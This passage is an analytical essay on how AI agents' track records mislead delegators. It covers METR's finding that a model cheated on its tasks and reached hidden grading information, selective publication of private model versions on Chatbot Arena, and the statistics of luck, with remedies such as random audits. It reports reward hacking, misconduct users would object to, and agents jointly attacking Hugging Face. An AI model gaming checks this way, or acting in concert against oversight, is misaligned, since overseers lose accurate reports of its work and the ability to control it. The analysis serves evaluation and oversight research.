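Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have done some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes is accurate only if the model could have done all those tasks honestly. Discarding them biases the result if the model cheats mostly on tasks it would otherwise fail. Doing so also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

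METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, which rules out two of them. The third has an interval of 5 to 40 hours and depends on how well METR detected cheating. METR therefore relied on other test results supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI to judge the model, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

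### What a delegator would record

METR runs roughly a thousand attempts per model, looks for cheating using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and has several people review the suspicious attempts. Few delegators could check attempts this thoroughly. A delegator that looked only at whether the finished work passed its test would have recorded every cheating attempt as a success. It would have credited the model with a horizon of over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, whereas METR's standard rule gives about a day and a half.

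Suppose an agent receives 100 jobs. It does 50 properly, cheats on 30 in ways that pass the delegator's check, and openly fails the other 20. A competitor does 70 of 100 properly and openly fails 30. The delegator records a success rate of 80% for the cheating agent and 70% for the honest one. It then moves the honest agent's work to the cheating agent, and the number of good results on that work falls from 70 to 50 per 100 jobs.

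The delegator would have to catch more than a third of the cheating to rank the two agents correctly. Until it does, re-delegation can't repair the damage, because only the 20 open failures trigger a second attempt.

Misconduct may be much rarer in ordinary work than in METR's tests, which would make it harder to find in a record. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports OpenAI's estimate, based on its employees' real coding tasks. In about one task in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. That category is wider than cheating on a test, so the rate isn't comparable with METR's. At that rate, if incidents occur independently, a record of 100 jobs has a 78% chance of containing none.

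Even a horizon that nobody has gamed is a poor guide to which jobs to delegate. One of the method's main authors at METR (2026) warns in a January post on its limits that a horizon of a given length does not make all shorter tasks safe to hand over, since some are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with faulty marking on fewer than 1% of them, which is more evidence than most agents' records will ever contain.

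### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

In METR's test, the model distorted its own score. Owners can also distort a score by choosing which results become public, even if the model doesn't cheat.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. A language model that scores 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

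*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million contests and 243 models. It found that some developers tested several versions of a model under anonymous labels, saw the scores in private, and released only the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 such versions before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten active in the first three months of 2025. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

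To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of a model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. With gaps this size, the higher-scoring model would win only about 52% and 55% of direct contests, but its rank can change noticeably when many competitors have similar scores. Each comparison involved just one pair. The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

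They also simulated more versions, but the paper's text gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replies that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and says this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

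A rough calculation supports the part of Arena's estimate that is due to luck. After 3,000 votes against similar opponents, a score has a random error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. Real differences between versions can add to the gap, and new votes won't remove those differences.

Arena also points out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their difference was statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. Arena adds that every developer may test private versions, that its policy has been public since March 2024, and that a good test should help developers find their best model. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by Arena's first response on social media because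 he thought it avoided the main problem, that companies could test dozens of models and leave the weaker scores unpublished.

Selecting the best version is reasonable if customers then get that version and voters like it for reasons that matter to them. The Llama 4 launch failed the first condition because Meta had entered a separate version customised to appeal to voters. Arena acknowledged this in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). It said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and added the publicly released version for a separate ranking.

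A model can also become better liked without a similar gain in general ability. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mix containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena answered that the test uses a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain in public voting.

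### What changed in the rules

By September 2025, the site's policy explicitly allowed developers to test multiple versions before release. The site, then called LMArena, also marked scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived (LMArena, 2025).

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, published in April 2026, requires a developer that offers a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the model if the released version turns out to be different. The requirement covers early public releases but not every private test.

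Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or withhold the score. A developer can still withdraw an unreleased version, and Arena sends the results of such tests only to the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked for every result to stay public permanently and for a limit on private versions, for example three at a time, but the policy includes neither measure.

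### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose 27 agents each do 70% of jobs properly, and a delegator tries each of them on 50 jobs. Chance alone gives each agent's score a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true rate:

0.70 + 2.0 × 0.065 = 0.83.

The delegator should therefore expect the apparent winner to score about 83% (82.4% by exact calculation), although it is no better than the others. An owner with 27 versions of one agent can get the same result by publishing only the best record.

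On its next 50 jobs, the winner will probably score around 70%. A delegator could mistake this fall for build-then-defect and give the work to another agent, even though the winner has not changed. The delegator might then make the same mistake with the next winner.

More data removes this kind of error but not error caused by cheating. The table compares the 27 honest agents with one agent that also does 70% of jobs properly but disguises half of its failures as successes.

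| Jobs per agent | Expected best score of 27 honest agents | Score of an agent that hides half its failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 85%, give or take 10 points |
| 500 | 74% | 85%, give or take 3 points |
| 5,000 | 71% | 85%, give or take 1 point |

The honest agents' best score approaches the true rate of 70% as the sample grows. The cheating agent's score settles at 85%, so more data makes the delegator more confident in a wrong number. An agent that learns to hide more of its failures will raise its score over time.

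Luck also affects real leaderboards, though usually less than in this example. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two models tied for first with 79.2%, of which the paper attributes an estimated 0.9 points to luck. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. With 27 equally able agents and 500 tasks, the calculation above gives an excess of about four points. The real excess is smaller partly because models differ in ability and tend to succeed on the same tasks, both of which limit how much luck can raise the top score.

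### Matching the remedy to the problem

Hidden tests prevent developers from training a model on the exact questions. They don't reduce the effect of luck, as Xu and colleagues point out, because a private test with few tasks is as noisy as a public one. They also work only if the questions and answers stay hidden. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information that the test was supposed to keep from it, so the delegator has to prevent the agent from accessing the marking system as well as keep its contents secret.

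Fresh tasks correct well for luck if the delegator chooses the winner first and then estimates its reliability from the new results alone. Xu and colleagues checked their method in a similar way, ranking the models on half the tasks and measuring them on the other half. Across 14 sets of tasks, their correction reduced the average error in the top model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. But fresh tasks won't expose an agent that can fool the same checker again, and good ones are expensive. METR's January post describes both building the tasks and timing people on them as very costly.

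In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that need human judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. People can notice when work meets a formal requirement but has no value, but they have time to judge only a limited number of jobs.

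Requiring owners to register every version of an agent before its first test would address selective publication. If an owner has to disclose that its 83% was the best of 27 results, a delegator can allow for luck or ask for another test. Owners should also have to register which version the customer will get, and later checks should confirm that they haven't replaced it. Registration can't reveal experiments that an owner runs privately, and an owner could register versions under different names. It also doesn't help if the registered agent cheats.

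Random audits are the most direct answer to cheating, because they check whether accepted work is good. In the earlier example, the delegator accepted 80 jobs, 30 of which were fake. If it thoroughly examines ten of those 80 at random, the chance that it finds no fakes is below 1%. The audit also corrects the score. If five-eighths of the accepted jobs prove genuine, the agent's score falls from 80% to 50%. Audits are less likely to catch rare misconduct, since ten audits have only about a 2.5% chance of finding something that happens once in 400 jobs.

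Auditors also need access and independence. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Auditing a few agents to judge a whole group is risky if the agents share a model or communicate with each other. METR's investigators found in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). This is evidence that agents may not fail independently. A delegator that uses many agents should therefore audit for shared failures and keep a way to stop all the agents at once.
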